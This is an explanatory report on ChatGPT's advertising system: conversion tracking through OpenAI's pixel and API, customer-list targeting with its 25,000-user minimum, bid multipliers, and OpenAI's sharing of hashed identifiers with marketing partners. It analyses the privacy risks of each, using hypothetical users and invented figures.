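Suppose a user in Ohio asks ChatGPT how to hold a wedding for 60 guests on $4,000. An ad for a shop that sells table decorations appears below the answer. The user clicks it, looks at a few pages, logs in with an email address and places an order for $180.

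### From the ad to the order

In April 2026, Buchodi recorded one account's traffic and traced this kind of path from the ad to the merchant's website. The ad reached the user's device in the same data stream as ChatGPT's answer. This is compatible with OpenAI's claim that separate systems produce the two, since software can combine them just before sending.

The ad came with encrypted tokens, strings of characters that can't be read without a key. OpenAI has since documented a token called oppref, which it adds to the end of the advertiser's web address when someone clicks. OpenAI uses it to connect a later purchase with that click. OpenAI can probably also trace the click to an account and a conversation, but this is an inference, because outsiders can't read the token.

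ChatGPT opened the advertiser's link in its own browser view instead of the device's usual browser. An app can often see which pages people visit in this kind of view. The capture doesn't show that ChatGPT records those pages, and OpenAI could count sales without doing so, because the shop can report them itself.

On the merchant's site, Buchodi found that OpenAI's pixel, a piece of code that advertisers add to their web pages, had saved the token in a cookie that lasts 30 days. It is a first-party cookie, which means it belongs to the merchant's site and other websites can't read it. If the Ohio user came back in the same browser ten days later and ordered more decorations, the pixel could still connect the order with the ad.

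Buchodi also saw the pixel sending reports to OpenAI. OpenAI's developer instructions, *JavaScript Pixel*, now confirm both the cookie and the reports, though they don't mention 30 days. OpenAI announced the pixel on 5 May, after Buchodi had seen it.

### What the shop sends to OpenAI

The pixel can send OpenAI a record when a visitor views a page, adds an item to the basket, starts to pay or places an order. The record can include the names and prices of the items. Other kinds of business can use the pixel to report that someone has booked an appointment, started a free trial or asked for a quote. In advertising, a conversion is an action the advertiser wants, such as a purchase or a sign-up.

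OpenAI considers the pixel less reliable on its own than in combination with the Conversions API, a channel through which the shop's server reports conversions directly. According to OpenAI's *Conversions API*, the shop can send these details about the customer with each report:

- the oppref token and a separate reference for the browser;
- a hashed email address and a hashed customer number;
- the country, city and postcode;
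- the IP address, which identifies an internet connection, and the type of browser.

Hashing turns an email address into a string that nobody can read directly, but the same address always produces the same string. OpenAI has its users' email addresses, so it can hash them too and look for a match. OpenAI asks for the location and IP address unhashed.

All these details are optional, but OpenAI has made it easy for advertisers to send some of them without deciding to. OpenAI's *Conversion Measurement* describes "automatic advanced matching", in which the pixel detects customer details that people type into a website's forms, hashes them in the browser and sends them with the conversion. This is now the default for new website pixels, and OpenAI set 17 August as the date to turn it on for existing ones. Advertisers could opt out, but the person filling in the form can't change the setting.

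Some of this data is about people who have never clicked an ad. Another version of OpenAI's *Conversions API* recommends that advertisers send all conversions, including those without a token. This lets OpenAI count purchases by people who saw an ad but didn't click it, but OpenAI may also receive data about an order from someone who has never used ChatGPT. The API also accepts sales made in physical shops and over the phone, so a customer who gives a shop an email address for a receipt could end up in the data.

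Advertisers must tell visitors about this collection and get their consent where the law requires it. The pixel treats visitors as having consented unless the website has configured it otherwise or it finds a stored refusal. According to PPC Land, OpenAI's US privacy policy dated 30 April was the first to state explicitly that the company receives purchase data from advertisers.

| What travels | From | To |
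|---|---|---|
| The ad and its tokens | OpenAI | The user's device |
| The oppref token in the link | OpenAI | The shop's website, through the user's browser |
| Page views, items, prices and orders | The shop | OpenAI |
| Hashed email address, location, IP address | The shop | OpenAI |
| Totals for views, clicks, spending and conversions | OpenAI | The shop |
| The text of the chat | The user | OpenAI |

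When someone makes a purchase, the shop passes individual records to OpenAI and gets totals back. A day after the launch, Battelle summed up OpenAI's position on data as "we will lease it in aggregate and target you personally", but "lease" is the wrong word for purchase records because they come from the shop.

### Whether a purchase affects later ads

OpenAI uses conversion data both to count sales and to choose ads. When it announced the pixel and the API in May, it wrote that "stronger signals help us show more relevant ads" and improve how it matches them. At the end of August, it called the two tools foundations for "measurement and optimization".

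Optimization means using past results to decide where an ad should appear next. In May, advertisers could measure purchases but couldn't ask OpenAI to optimize for them, according to Mobile Dev Memo. By July, they could choose a type of conversion and have OpenAI direct their ads to users it predicted would complete it. In one version, the advertiser still pays for each click, but OpenAI's system tries to show the ad to users whose clicks are likely to lead to a sale.

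Suppose the decoration shop gets 1,000 clicks from chats about choosing a venue and 1,000 from chats about laying tables. The venue clicks lead to 5 orders and the table clicks lead to 40. A click from a chat about tables is worth about eight times as much to the shop, so the system should favour those chats. Someone in Texas who asks about centrepieces next month may see the ad partly because of what the Ohio user bought. OpenAI can do this by learning which kinds of chat lead to sales, without keeping a profile of either person.

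A more personal use would be to show the Ohio user ads for wedding cakes because they had bought decorations. Advertisers can set an option for each event OpenAI receives that excludes it from "future user-level personalization". The option is off by default. "Future" could mean that OpenAI hasn't started using purchases this way, or that today's purchase can only influence later ads. The wording suggests that OpenAI wants to be able to personalize ads with individual purchases, but it doesn't prove that the company already does.

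Users would have trouble learning this from the settings. OpenAI tells them that personalization can use signals from their "broader ChatGPT experience", and few people would think that includes an order from a decoration shop. Turning off "Personalize ads" should prevent such a use, but only the advertiser can exclude a particular purchase.

The purchase data that advertisers send to OpenAI can also be sensitive. WeightWatchers is among the companies whose results OpenAI has publicized. If such a company reports a new member's hashed email address, OpenAI may learn that a particular ChatGPT user has joined a weight-loss programme, even if they have never mentioned their weight in a chat. Keeping ads away from conversations about personal health wouldn't prevent this, because the information comes from the advertiser.

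### What OpenAI reports back

The first reports gave advertisers little detail. In February, OpenAI promised totals such as views and clicks. In March, advertisers in a test group were receiving a weekly spreadsheet with basic figures for both, according to The Keyword's *OpenAI Tests Self-serve Ads Manager*. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT ads will soon reach more users* reported around then that advertisers had to commit roughly $200,000 upfront for a service that gave them little information on results.

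The current reports in Ads Manager contain views, clicks, spending, the share of views that lead to a click, the average cost per click and per thousand views, and conversions. OpenAI updates views and clicks about every 15 minutes. None of these figures includes a user's name or any part of a conversation, so the reports fit OpenAI's promise of aggregate reporting.

A click total can still describe one person. If OpenAI reports no clicks by 2.00 pm and one by 2.15, and the shop's own website records show a single visitor from ChatGPT at 2.07, the shop can match the click to that visitor. If the visitor then logs in, the shop also has a name. OpenAI could prevent this match by withholding totals below a minimum number of clicks, but it hasn't published such a minimum. The risk is modest because the shop would have recorded the visit and the login anyway.

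The conversion total is also partly an estimate. When OpenAI can't connect some reported purchases with an ad, it may estimate how many of them came from ads, based on patterns in the purchases it has connected. If OpenAI connects 40 orders with ads and estimates that another 10 came from ads, the total could be 50. The shop couldn't identify the extra 10 customers from that total, because OpenAI hasn't identified them either.

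### What measurement companies add

OpenAI also works with outside companies that measure the effect of ads. PPC Land's *ChatGPT Ads gains app attribution in 7 markets* (2026) reported in July that AppsFlyer and Adjust had begun connecting ChatGPT ads with app installations and what people did in the app afterwards. Until then, app makers had no supported way to prove that a click had led to a download.

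The list was much longer by 5 October, when *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) summarised the company's announcement. Hightouch, Tealium and LiveRamp help advertisers send conversion data to OpenAI from the systems they already use. AppsFlyer, Adjust, Branch and others work out which ad should get credit for a sale, which is known as attribution. OpenAI was also exploring work with Haus, Measured and WorkMagic on experiments that compare sales in different places.

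Attribution companies can make aggregate reporting less protective in practice, because some of them recognise individuals by their own methods. Branch says in its instructions that it credits conversions to ChatGPT ads using its "Persona graph", its records of which devices and browsers seem to belong to the same person. It doesn't need OpenAI's token for this, but it collects the token and returns it to OpenAI with every later conversion by that user. An advertiser's measurement company may therefore have a record that a particular person came from a ChatGPT ad, even though OpenAI reports only totals.

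The geographic experiments need much less personal data, because nobody has to know which customers saw an ad. An advertiser might run ads in ten cities and leave them out of ten similar ones. If sales rise by 6% in the first group and by 2% in the second, the ads probably account for about four percentage points of the increase. WorkMagic, using its own methods, found a statistically significant increase in sales for Dose, a wellness brand, with new customers making 67% of the additional purchases. OpenAI chose which results to publicize, so they don't represent how ChatGPT ads usually perform.

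A product from StackAdapt, one of OpenAI's advertising partners, is harder to reconcile with the promise. It now lets advertisers show more ads on internet-connected televisions and websites to people who saw their ad in ChatGPT, according to Rijo (2026) in *StackAdapt lets advertisers retarget ChatGPT ad viewers on CTV and display*. Advertisers can also combine information about who saw the ads with their own customer records. StackAdapt hasn't explained how it matches a view in ChatGPT with a person or household elsewhere.

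When someone views an ad without clicking, the advertiser has no website visit to work from. To reach that viewer again on a television, some company has to recognise the person, the household or a device. The matching could happen in a closed system where the advertiser never sees a name, or StackAdapt could be using "viewers" loosely to mean people who clicked. But if OpenAI supplies a signal for each viewer, its partner is receiving more than totals, even if the advertiser gets only a group of people it can target with ads.

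### Guessing the chat from a link

An advertiser can learn something about an individual's conversation without any of these partners. The Ads Manager screen for setting up an ad group has fields for both context hints and tracking parameters, according to the guide *OpenAI Ads Setup & Conversion Tracking*. A tracking parameter is a label in the ad's link that the advertiser can read when a visitor arrives. OpenAI lets advertisers add fixed labels and keeps them in the link when someone clicks.

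Suppose the decoration shop creates an ad group with the hint "planning a wedding on a small budget" and uses the label "budget-wedding" only in that group's link. When the Ohio user clicks the link and logs in to the shop's site, the shop can store "budget-wedding" with the user's name. The shop then has a fairly good idea of what the user was discussing with ChatGPT, even though it received no transcript.

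The accuracy of this guess depends on how closely OpenAI follows the hint. The table uses invented numbers for two sets of 10,000 views. In both sets, people are more likely to click when the ad fits their conversation.

| What the chat is about | Share who click | Views, close matching | Clicks, close matching | Views, loose matching | Clicks, loose matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wedding on a small budget | 2% | 7,000 | 140 | 2,000 | 40 |
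| Another wedding | 1% | 1,500 | 15 | 3,000 | 30 |
| Something else | 0.2% | 1,500 | 3 | 5,000 | 10 |

With close matching, 140 of the 158 people who click, or 89%, were discussing a wedding on a small budget. With loose matching, only half of the 80 people who click were, although 70 were discussing some kind of wedding. Either way, the advertiser's guess about the conversation is more reliable for people who click than for people who only see the ad, because people click less often on irrelevant ads.

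The shop can't tell which column describes its case, because it doesn't see the chats. SE Ranking found that about one ad in seven was off-topic, which fits the closer matching better, but the rate was much higher in some subjects. OpenAI may also have chosen the ad because of its text or landing page, so even a relevant chat may not match the hint. If ad personalization is on, OpenAI may have chosen the ad because of a chat from last month.

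Even a perfect match would reveal only the subject of the chat. The user might be helping a sister with her wedding or writing a short story about one. The click might also have come from a friend who received the link in a message. OpenAI's automated checks also visit landing pages with the tracking labels in place, and the shop's software may count these as paid visits, although the checks won't log in or buy anything.

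A shop can use a guess that is right most of the time. It might show the customer its cheapest sets first, or decide that someone on a tight budget needs a discount. It might also keep the label "budget-wedding" in its customer database after the wedding. The customer can delete their ads data in ChatGPT, but that won't remove the label from the shop's database.

Advertisers have been able to make much the same inference from search ads for years. A shop can buy the phrase "cheap wedding decorations" on a search engine, give that ad its own link and conclude that a visitor who arrives through the link was probably looking for something cheap. The shop can be more confident of this than with a ChatGPT ad, because exact keywords limit when an ad appears more strictly than context hints do, and the search engine may report the terms people used.

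A context hint can describe a situation instead of a few search terms, so an advertiser can make a different kind of guess about the person who clicks. A shop could write "couples who have cut their guest list because a parent lost their job", which hardly anyone would type into a search engine. The hint might work poorly, and OpenAI's rule on serious financial hardship might exclude many of the chats it fits. If it did work, though, a click would suggest more about a family's circumstances than a search for cheap decorations would.

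### The decision not to report prompts

Many advertisers want OpenAI to replace this guesswork with data. Zéa Hirsh of the marketing agency Collective Measures complained that "we can't see exactly what users are asking when our ads are served", in comments to Adweek quoted in EMARKETER's *ChatGPT advertisers push for prompt-level reporting and stronger placement insights*. An advertiser that pays for clicks but makes no sales would want to know whether its website is poor or OpenAI is showing its ad in the wrong conversations.

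Other advertisers are satisfied with conversion data, which can show that an ad produces sales without revealing what anyone typed. In June, Sebastian Bonnet of the Australian agency Impressive said the new conversion data had made ChatGPT ads easier to sell to clients, who were used to getting such data from Google and Meta, according to AdNews' *Advertisers say ChatGPT Ads have closed the measurement gap*.

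Southern reported on 26 November that OpenAI isn't planning prompt-level reports. OpenAI could still introduce them later, but for now advertisers don't get this very revealing data.

If reports included prompts, an advertiser could identify some customers even with the names removed. For example, a report to a wedding decorations shop might list a click at 2.07 pm beside the prompt "wedding for 60, $4,000, has to be before Mum's operation in June". The shop could check its own records for a customer who logged in a few minutes later and add the mother's operation to that person's account. Reporting the search queries that OpenAI's system writes, instead of the prompts, would be safer if the queries left out the operation, but the shop would still learn something about the customer from a query such as "cheap wedding decorations needed by June".

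OpenAI could address part of the complaint by giving advertisers click totals by topic. It might report that 400 clicks came from chats about weddings and 90 from chats about birthdays, and leave out any topic with fewer than 50 clicks. As long as the topics were broad, advertisers could spot serious mismatches without learning about unusual circumstances.

Search Engine Journal compares OpenAI's approach with Google's in 2011, when Google began withholding search terms from website owners but still gave advertisers information about the searches that led to their ads. OpenAI offers advertisers detailed conversion tracking but not users' prompts, so in this respect it protects users' words better than Google did.

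The limits also make OpenAI hard to check. Digiday says the company is grading its own homework, since advertisers depend on its figures and can't confirm that a real person saw an ad. Dave Dugan, who runs OpenAI's ad business, called measurement by third parties "a natural evolution". In October OpenAI said it was developing pilots with the verification companies DoubleVerify and IAS to evaluate whether ads appear in suitable places. These companies can open a news article to see what surrounds an ad, but letting them open a private chat would break OpenAI's promise about conversations. They could use test chats or broad labels from OpenAI instead, though with labels they would still be relying partly on OpenAI's word.

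### Messages to an advertiser

OpenAI's exception for messages that users choose to send to an advertiser could matter more if advertisers start answering users inside ChatGPT. In August, MarTech's *OpenAI ad experiment could change what happens after the click* described an apparent test in which clicking an ad opens a conversation with the business's AI agent. The agent answers questions, recommends products and collects details from possible customers, who would no longer have to visit a website to provide them.

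People could easily tell such an agent more than they would enter in a contact form. The Ohio user, who has just been explaining a wedding budget to ChatGPT, might go on to tell the shop's agent that only $180 is left for decorations because the caterer raised its price. If the shop received this message, it wouldn't have to guess anything from a link, and it might also have the user's email address. The user would have chosen to send the message, but that choice would mean little if the agent looked so much like ChatGPT that the user didn't notice the change. OpenAI's promise should still keep the earlier chat private from the shop, except for whatever the user repeats.

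## Customer lists: targeting people by email address and phone number

In October 2026 the news site 404 Media bought two ads in ChatGPT to find out how advertisers can target them. Both ads read "ChatGPT isn't private. OpenAI hires humans to read users' chats" and linked to the site's article about contractors who read users' prompts. In the context hint, 404 Media asked for people discussing privacy, "the privacy of ChatGPT chats themselves", or current technology and AI.

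*How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts* (Cox, 2026) reported that advertisers can also upload a list of people they want to reach. The list can contain email addresses, phone numbers, hashed versions of either, or Android advertising IDs, which identify individual phones. OpenAI checks which entries belong to ChatGPT users, and the advertiser can then target those users as a group.

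Zach Edwards, co-founder of DecryptAds, which collects data on online ads for research, told Cox that OpenAI was behaving like most other huge companies that start making money from their audiences. He accused them of "boiling the frog and hoping their users won't notice" what the ads mean for privacy. OpenAI replied that being on a list "does not, by itself, cause an ad to be shown", according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone Number and Android ID* (2026). OpenAI also said that targeting a list requires at least 25,000 matched users, and that advertisers can't see who matched or pick out individuals.

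404 Media apparently didn't try a customer list. Cox wrote in a newsletter published the same day, *ChatGPT Ads Target Your Phone Number, Email*, that the test ad used nobody's personal data. The test showed that an outsider can buy an ad and attach a context hint, but it didn't measure how well list matching works. Cox wrote that "anyone with 5 minutes on their hands" could target people by phone number or email address. Five minutes may be enough to buy an ad, but few people have contact details for 25,000 ChatGPT users.

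### From a file to an audience

OpenAI calls these lists custom audiences. An entrepreneur shared screenshots of the feature on 14 May, according to PPC Land. OpenAI published instructions in July and has since revised them. Suppose the grocery delivery service from the potluck example wants to reach its existing customers. According to OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign*, the process now works like this:

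1. **Upload.** The grocer exports its customers' details to a file of up to 500 MB. One file can mix email addresses, phone numbers and Android advertising IDs.
2. **Normalization.** People type the same address in different ways, so OpenAI's software puts each entry into a standard form. It changes "Maya@Example.com" to "maya@example.com" and removes spaces at either end. It also strips spaces and dashes from phone numbers, which must include a country code.
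3. **Hashing.** The grocer can hash the addresses and phone numbers before uploading them, using a standard method called SHA-256. This turns each one into a string of 64 characters. A single capital letter would produce a completely different string, so an advertiser that hashes its own list has to normalize it first.
4. **Matching.** OpenAI looks for the entries among its users, which usually takes 20 to 30 minutes. Maya's email address produces a match only if OpenAI has the same address for her. Duplicates, invalid entries and people OpenAI can't find don't count.
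5. **Use.** The grocer can show a campaign only to people on the list (inclusion), show it to everyone except them (exclusion), or bid more or less for them.
6. **Deletion.** OpenAI deletes the uploaded file after processing, usually within 24 hours. The audience remains, and the grocer can keep using it and add or remove people.

Cox asked whether OpenAI hashes the readable addresses it receives, as Meta does. OpenAI didn't answer, and repeated that advertisers can upload either hashed or readable addresses. Dellinger (2026) worried in *Here's How ChatGPT Is Targeting You With Ads* that readable data could be exposed before OpenAI deletes it.

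Hashing matters most for people who don't use ChatGPT. OpenAI already has its users' email addresses, so from a readable upload it mainly learns which users are on the grocer's list. But if Maya has no account, a readable upload gives OpenAI an address it may never have had. A hash reveals less, but it protects phone numbers poorly because there are at most 10 billion ten-digit American numbers, and a computer could hash them all and look for a match.

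Deleting the file also leaves the more useful information in place, because OpenAI has to keep some record of which accounts belong to the audience in order to show or withhold ads. Under OpenAI's *Ad Tools Data Processing Addendum* (2026), the company does the matching as a data processor, meaning it handles the list on the advertiser's behalf and not for its own purposes. For most other uses, OpenAI and the advertiser each act independently, and OpenAI's terms allow it to use audience data to develop and improve its own products. It isn't clear which arrangement applies after the matching to the information that Maya is one of the grocer's customers.

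### How a list changes the auction

A bid multiplier raises or lowers an advertiser's maximum bid when the person seeing the ad is on a chosen list. It can be from 0.1x to 10x. OpenAI suggests, for example, 2x for high-value customers or 0.5x for people the advertiser cares less about. If someone is on several lists, the highest multiplier applies.

In the potluck auction, the grocery delivery service (A) bid $5 with a relevance of 0.4, and the enchilada shop (B) bid $3 with a relevance of 0.9. Suppose the user is on A's customer list and A has set a 2x multiplier.

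| User | A's bid | A's score | B's score | Winner | Price per click |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not on A's list | $5 | 2.0 | 2.7 | B | $2.22 |
| On A's list, 2x | $10 | 4.0 | 2.7 | A | $6.75 |

A now beats B and pays 2.7 ÷ 0.4, or $6.75, for a click. The user typed the same words in both cases. Any multiplier above 1.35 would have let A win. Setting it at 10x wouldn't cost A any more in this auction, because B's score determines the price.

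An exclusion can also change the result. Suppose B excludes recent customers, and the user bought an enchilada kit from B last month. B's ad is then ineligible, and A can win without a multiplier. The user couldn't tell that the purchase had affected the choice.

Researchers would have trouble detecting these effects too. Bot Mutiny describes ChatGPT Ad Library, a site that sends ChatGPT typical consumer questions and records the ads. The site says it has collected at least 43,410 ads across 415,289 placements. But a test account is unlikely to be on any shop's customer list, so the collection probably contains few ads shown because of such a list. Real customers may also see more loosely related ads than SE Ranking found in its tests, because a high multiplier can make up for low relevance.

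An advertiser can also use a list to learn more about who clicked an ad. If the grocer runs a campaign only for people on its list and uses a separate link for it, a visitor who arrives through that link is almost certainly an existing customer, even if they don't log in, though the grocer wouldn't know which one.

### Why there is a minimum of 25,000

Without a minimum list size, an advertiser could upload one address and aim an ad at one person. The computer scientist Aleksandra Korolova explained why this is dangerous in *Privacy Violations Using Microtargeted Ads* (2011), a case study of Facebook. An advertiser that already knew a few facts about someone could choose targeting options that only that person matched. It could then add a guess about something private, such as the person's sexual orientation, to the targeting. If the advertiser saw that Facebook had delivered the ad, the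 guess was probably right.

A minimum audience size makes this harder, because a view or click could have come from anyone in the audience. But a low minimum is easy to get around. In *Facebook's Advertising Platform* (2018), Korolova and Irfan Faizullabhoy described how an advertiser could reach Facebook's very small minimum by adding people known to use ad blockers, so that only the intended target would see the ad. Facebook also required location targeting to cover a radius of at least one mile, but an advertiser could still narrow an ad to a single house by including some of these circles and excluding others.

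OpenAI's minimum makes the ad-blocker trick much harder, since an advertiser would need a list of thousands of suitable people instead of a handful. It is also the first specific number for the "guardrails to prevent narrow ads targeting" that OpenAI mentioned in February. The minimum is 25,000 matched users, although Cox and Dellinger both described it as 25,000 entries in the uploaded list. If 60% of a list matched, the advertiser would need about 41,700 entries. Craig Graham, who runs a consultancy, warned in July that lists matched only partially, according to PPC Land. OpenAI recommends audiences of at least 100,000.

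The July version of OpenAI's instructions applied the minimum to every list, including lists used to exclude people from ads. OpenAI dropped the minimum for exclusion lists around the end of August, in the same update that added Android advertising IDs. PPC Land reasons that a small inclusion list concentrates ads on a few identifiable people, while excluding people only removes them from the audience. The change helps a shop that has a few thousand recent customers and doesn't want to pay to advertise to them again.

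OpenAI requires at least 25,000 matched users to remain after exclusions. Without this minimum, an advertiser could also single someone out by including 30,000 people and excluding 29,999 of them.

The published rules don't cover every way of narrowing an audience. OpenAI doesn't say whether people who never see ads, such as Plus subscribers, count toward the 25,000. If they do, an advertiser could pad its list with them, as Korolova and Faizullabhoy did with people who used ad blockers, though it would need contact details for nearly 25,000 of them.

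Location looks like an easier way to single out one person. OpenAI lets most campaigns target individual postal codes where these are available, and its instructions don't mention a minimum audience size for a list combined with a location. The United States has more than 30,000 postal codes, so a list of 25,000 customers spread across the country would average less than one person per code. OpenAI may have an unpublished check for this. Its estimate of a user's location may also be too rough to isolate one person reliably.

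Advertisers might be able to use Ads Manager to learn whether a particular person has a ChatGPT account, though Dellinger is right that they can't use the tool to find that person's profile. Ads Manager marks audiences below 25,000 people as "exclusion only", and advertisers can add people one at a time. If an audience were one person short of that threshold, an advertiser could add a single address and see whether the mark disappeared. OpenAI could prevent this by making the threshold slightly random. More than a billion people use ChatGPT, so having an account isn't much of a secret.

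### Where the lists may come from

OpenAI doesn't allow advertisers to buy their customer lists. OpenAI's *Ad Tools Terms* (2026), published on 10 November, requires advertisers to promise that their data is "first-party", meaning they collected it themselves, and that none of it came from data brokers, companies that gather and sell personal information. Advertisers must also have given people the required notices and obtained any consent they need. OpenAI bans data about children and sensitive subjects, including health, financial distress and political opinions. Advertisers also can't give an audience a revealing name, so "customers behind on rent" would break the rules.

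OpenAI mostly has to trust advertisers about where their lists came from. A file of email addresses doesn't show whether a shop collected them at the till or bought them from a broker, especially if the shop has hashed them. OpenAI can reject a list, but it doesn't explain in its terms how it would recognise one bought from a broker.

OpenAI also forbids advertisers to use these tools to identify its users or infer information about them. OpenAI's *Advertising Terms* (2026) bars advertisers from using data collected through OpenAI's ads to build profiles of its users. The wedding decorations shop that saved "budget-wedding" beside a customer's name therefore seems to be breaking the rules, but OpenAI can't see the label because it is in the shop's own database.

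The ban on broker data has an exception for companies that do identity resolution (working out which records belong to the same person). They can match or hash a list for an advertiser, as long as they aren't the source of the list and don't add outside data to it. The exception could cover LiveRamp, which already helps advertisers send conversion data to OpenAI. *LiveRamp Expands OpenAI Deal With First-Party Data Targeting* (Osmundson, 2026) cites a report by The Information that LiveRamp was expanding the partnership to let companies target their own customers in ChatGPT.

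The difference between matching records and adding data can be small in practice. Suppose Maya gave the grocer her work address but uses a personal address for ChatGPT. OpenAI couldn't connect the two from the grocer's list alone, but an identity company that knows both addresses could. Adding the personal address to the list would seem to break OpenAI's rule, while only confirming that the two records belong to the same person might comply. Either way, Maya could see an ad because of an address she never gave the grocer.

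An advertiser might not need to upload a list. OpenAI's *Conversion Terms* also allow the company to create custom audiences for advertisers from the purchases and other actions they report. OpenAI could then add the Ohio user who ordered wedding decorations to an audience because of that order. OpenAI's instructions for custom audiences describe only uploaded lists, so it may not offer this yet.

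Edwards wants stronger laws on data brokers, according to Bot Mutiny. These laws would require advertisers that share sensitive personal information with companies like OpenAI to register as data brokers and give people a clear way to have their data removed. Registration seems excessive for a shop that uploads its own mailing list and doesn't sell data. A right to removal would address the problem more directly. OpenAI already requires advertisers to leave out people who have opted out, if respecting that choice means no longer sharing their data. But Maya could use a right to removal only if she knew that the grocer had uploaded her address.

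### Whether turning off personalization removes a user from lists

OpenAI doesn't make clear in its documents whether advertisers can still use a customer list to target someone who has turned off "Personalize ads". The label beside the switch mentions "past chats, activity, and preferences" but not advertisers' lists. Dellinger concluded that the opt-out doesn't seem to guarantee protection from such targeting. Dellinger asked OpenAI for more details but had no response by publication.

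Read literally, the help page for users also implies that customer lists still apply when personalization is off. OpenAI doesn't mention lists there among the things it stops using after a user opts out. It also includes advertisers' "targeting selections" among the things it considers when choosing an ad, separately from the signals that depend on personalization.

The best evidence that customer lists work only for users who have personalization on is OpenAI's advice against using custom audiences in the EEA and Switzerland until personalization is available there. OpenAI's privacy policy also makes ad personalization "subject to your settings", and an ad aimed at someone's email address is personalized in the ordinary sense. But the advice may just reflect European law, which could require consent for matching lists to users regardless of what the personalization setting does in America.

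OpenAI could say on its help page whether turning off personalization removes people from list matching, but the change to exclusions has made this easier for researchers to test. They could buy an ad on an unusual subject, such as repairing accordions, and ask a few hundred volunteers to discuss that subject with ChatGPT. They would put half of the volunteers on an exclusion list, and have half of each group turn personalization off. If turning it off removes people from list matching, excluded volunteers with personalization off would see the ad about as often as volunteers who weren't on the list, while excluded volunteers with it on wouldn't see the ad. This would test only exclusions, and OpenAI might treat inclusion lists differently.

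Until then, someone who wants to be certain has to avoid ads altogether. They can also ask a company to stop sharing their details. Using a separate email address for ChatGPT would prevent some matches, but a phone number or an Android advertising ID could still produce a match.

### Standard practice in an unfamiliar place

Cox calls this kind of targeting "pretty normal in the advertising world", and PPC Land compares it with Google's Customer Match and Meta's Custom Audiences. One can reasonably defend the practice, since the grocer already has Maya's address and could email her an offer directly. Showing her the offer in ChatGPT doesn't give the grocer her conversations, and OpenAI's minimum is far higher than the Facebook minimum that Korolova and Faizullabhoy criticised.

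Cox objects that most people who see an ad in ChatGPT won't realize it may be there because somebody uploaded their phone number. Cox doesn't cite a survey, but the guess is plausible. Maya gave her email address to the grocer to get her shopping delivered and to OpenAI to open an account, and she had little reason to think either company would compare it with the other's records.

A chatbot also makes the connection harder to notice. When someone keeps seeing a shop's ad on a social network a week after buying something, they may well suspect that the purchase had something to do with it. In the auction above, the potluck user sees A's ad partly because they are on A's list. Otherwise, they would have seen B's ad. But ChatGPT shows the ad below an answer to the user's own question, so they would naturally assume that it appeared because they were talking about food.

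OpenAI's explanation to users makes this misunderstanding more likely. On its help page, OpenAI says that ads use "information that stays within ChatGPT", which poorly describes a customer list uploaded by an advertiser. OpenAI may only mean that it doesn't pass the information on. In the passage on advertisers' data in its US privacy policy, OpenAI gives purchases as the example, not customer lists.

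Other companies also use customer lists, which helps justify OpenAI's use of them but does less to justify how little it tells users about them. OpenAI could fix much of this by having "About this ad" show when an advertiser's list helped select the ad. The advertiser would learn nothing new, and users would know which company to ask to remove them from its list.

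## Marketing cookies, outside trackers and the meaning of "never sell"

OpenAI also buys ads to promote ChatGPT on other companies' sites and apps. Much as the grocer did with its customer list, it gives a larger platform hashed email addresses and other identifiers so that the platform can recognise the people OpenAI wants to reach. OpenAI added this practice to its US privacy policy on 30 April 2026 and emailed users about it the same day.

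Suppose Maya uses the free version of ChatGPT and has an Instagram account under the same email address. OpenAI hashes the address and sends the result to Meta, which owns Instagram, along with the fact that she has signed up for the free version. Meta hashes its own users' addresses, finds the one that matches hers, and can show her an ad for a paid ChatGPT plan on Instagram. The shops that advertise in ChatGPT are not involved.

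| | Ads inside ChatGPT | OpenAI's ads elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Who advertises | Shops and other companies | OpenAI |
| Where Maya sees the ad | Below ChatGPT's answer | On Instagram, for example |
| Her conversations | OpenAI's software analyses them to choose the ad | OpenAI says it doesn't share them with its marketing partners |
| What OpenAI gives the other company | Totals, and a token in the link | Identifiers and basic facts about her account |
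| The setting that limits it | "Personalize ads" | "Marketing Privacy" |

### What OpenAI shares, and with whom

On a help page about its own marketing, OpenAI lists what it may give to "social networks and large advertising platforms":

- a cookie ID, which is a string of characters linked to a browser or device;
- an IP address;
- a hashed email address or phone number;
- basic commercial and browsing information, such as whether the person signed up for the free version or visited a page about a particular OpenAI product.

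OpenAI says it doesn't share conversations or uploaded documents, images and videos with these partners. It doesn't name the partners in its privacy policy, as PPC Land (2026) pointed out.

OpenAI says the identifiers "don't show your real life identity". That is true for a stranger who finds the string, but not for Meta, which can match it to an account that probably carries Maya's name. OpenAI says on the same page that its partners can use the identifiers to find people's accounts, which is why it sends them. Meta therefore learns that a particular person uses ChatGPT and doesn't pay for it. This reveals far less than a conversation would, and many people wouldn't mind Meta knowing it.

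OpenAI could in principle use conversations to target its own ads on other sites without breaking its promise not to share them. Under its privacy policy, prompts are personal data, and OpenAI may use personal data to promote its products on other sites. For example, it could pick out people who often ask about programming and send Meta only their hashed addresses for a campaign about a coding tool. Meta would receive no conversations but could guess what the people on the list had in common, much as the decoration shop could guess from its "budget-wedding" label. OpenAI's examples don't suggest that it does this.

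### The default and the ways to opt out

The Decoder's *ChatGPT now tracks users for ads by default* reports that WIRED found the setting already on for two free accounts but not for paying users. Two accounts are very few, but the result fits the policy, which lets OpenAI share the data unless a user opts out. The difference between free and paying users also makes commercial sense, because people who already pay are less obvious targets for an ad like OpenAI's own example, which promotes its expensive Pro plan to someone on the free version.

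Users can refuse in three ways:

- When logged in, they can open Settings, then Data Controls, then Marketing Privacy. This stops the sharing for the whole account.
- When logged out, they can use the same menu or the "Your Privacy Choices" link on OpenAI's website. This covers only the browser they are using, so they have to repeat it on a phone or a second computer.
- They can turn on Global Privacy Control, a browser signal that asks every website they visit not to sell or share their data.

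OpenAI presents Marketing Privacy and the ad personalization controls as separate settings, so Maya would have to change both to stop both practices. Turning off ads in ChatGPT probably wouldn't stop OpenAI from advertising to her on Instagram. OpenAI also doesn't mention asking its partners to delete the data they received before she opted out.

Teenagers have weaker protection from data sharing with marketing partners than from ads inside ChatGPT. OpenAI does not show those ads to anyone it predicts is under 18, but it rules out sharing data with the partners only for users it "know[s]" to be under 18. If a 16-year-old entered a false birth year, the age-prediction model might still identify them as under 18 and keep ads out of their ChatGPT, but it is debatable whether OpenAI would then "know" their age.

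### What "sell" and "share" mean in law

In everyday speech, a company sells data when somebody pays it for that data. If a shop paid OpenAI for the email addresses of people who had asked about weddings, that would be a sale. The April change is different because OpenAI pays Meta to show ads, so Meta receives both the money and the data.

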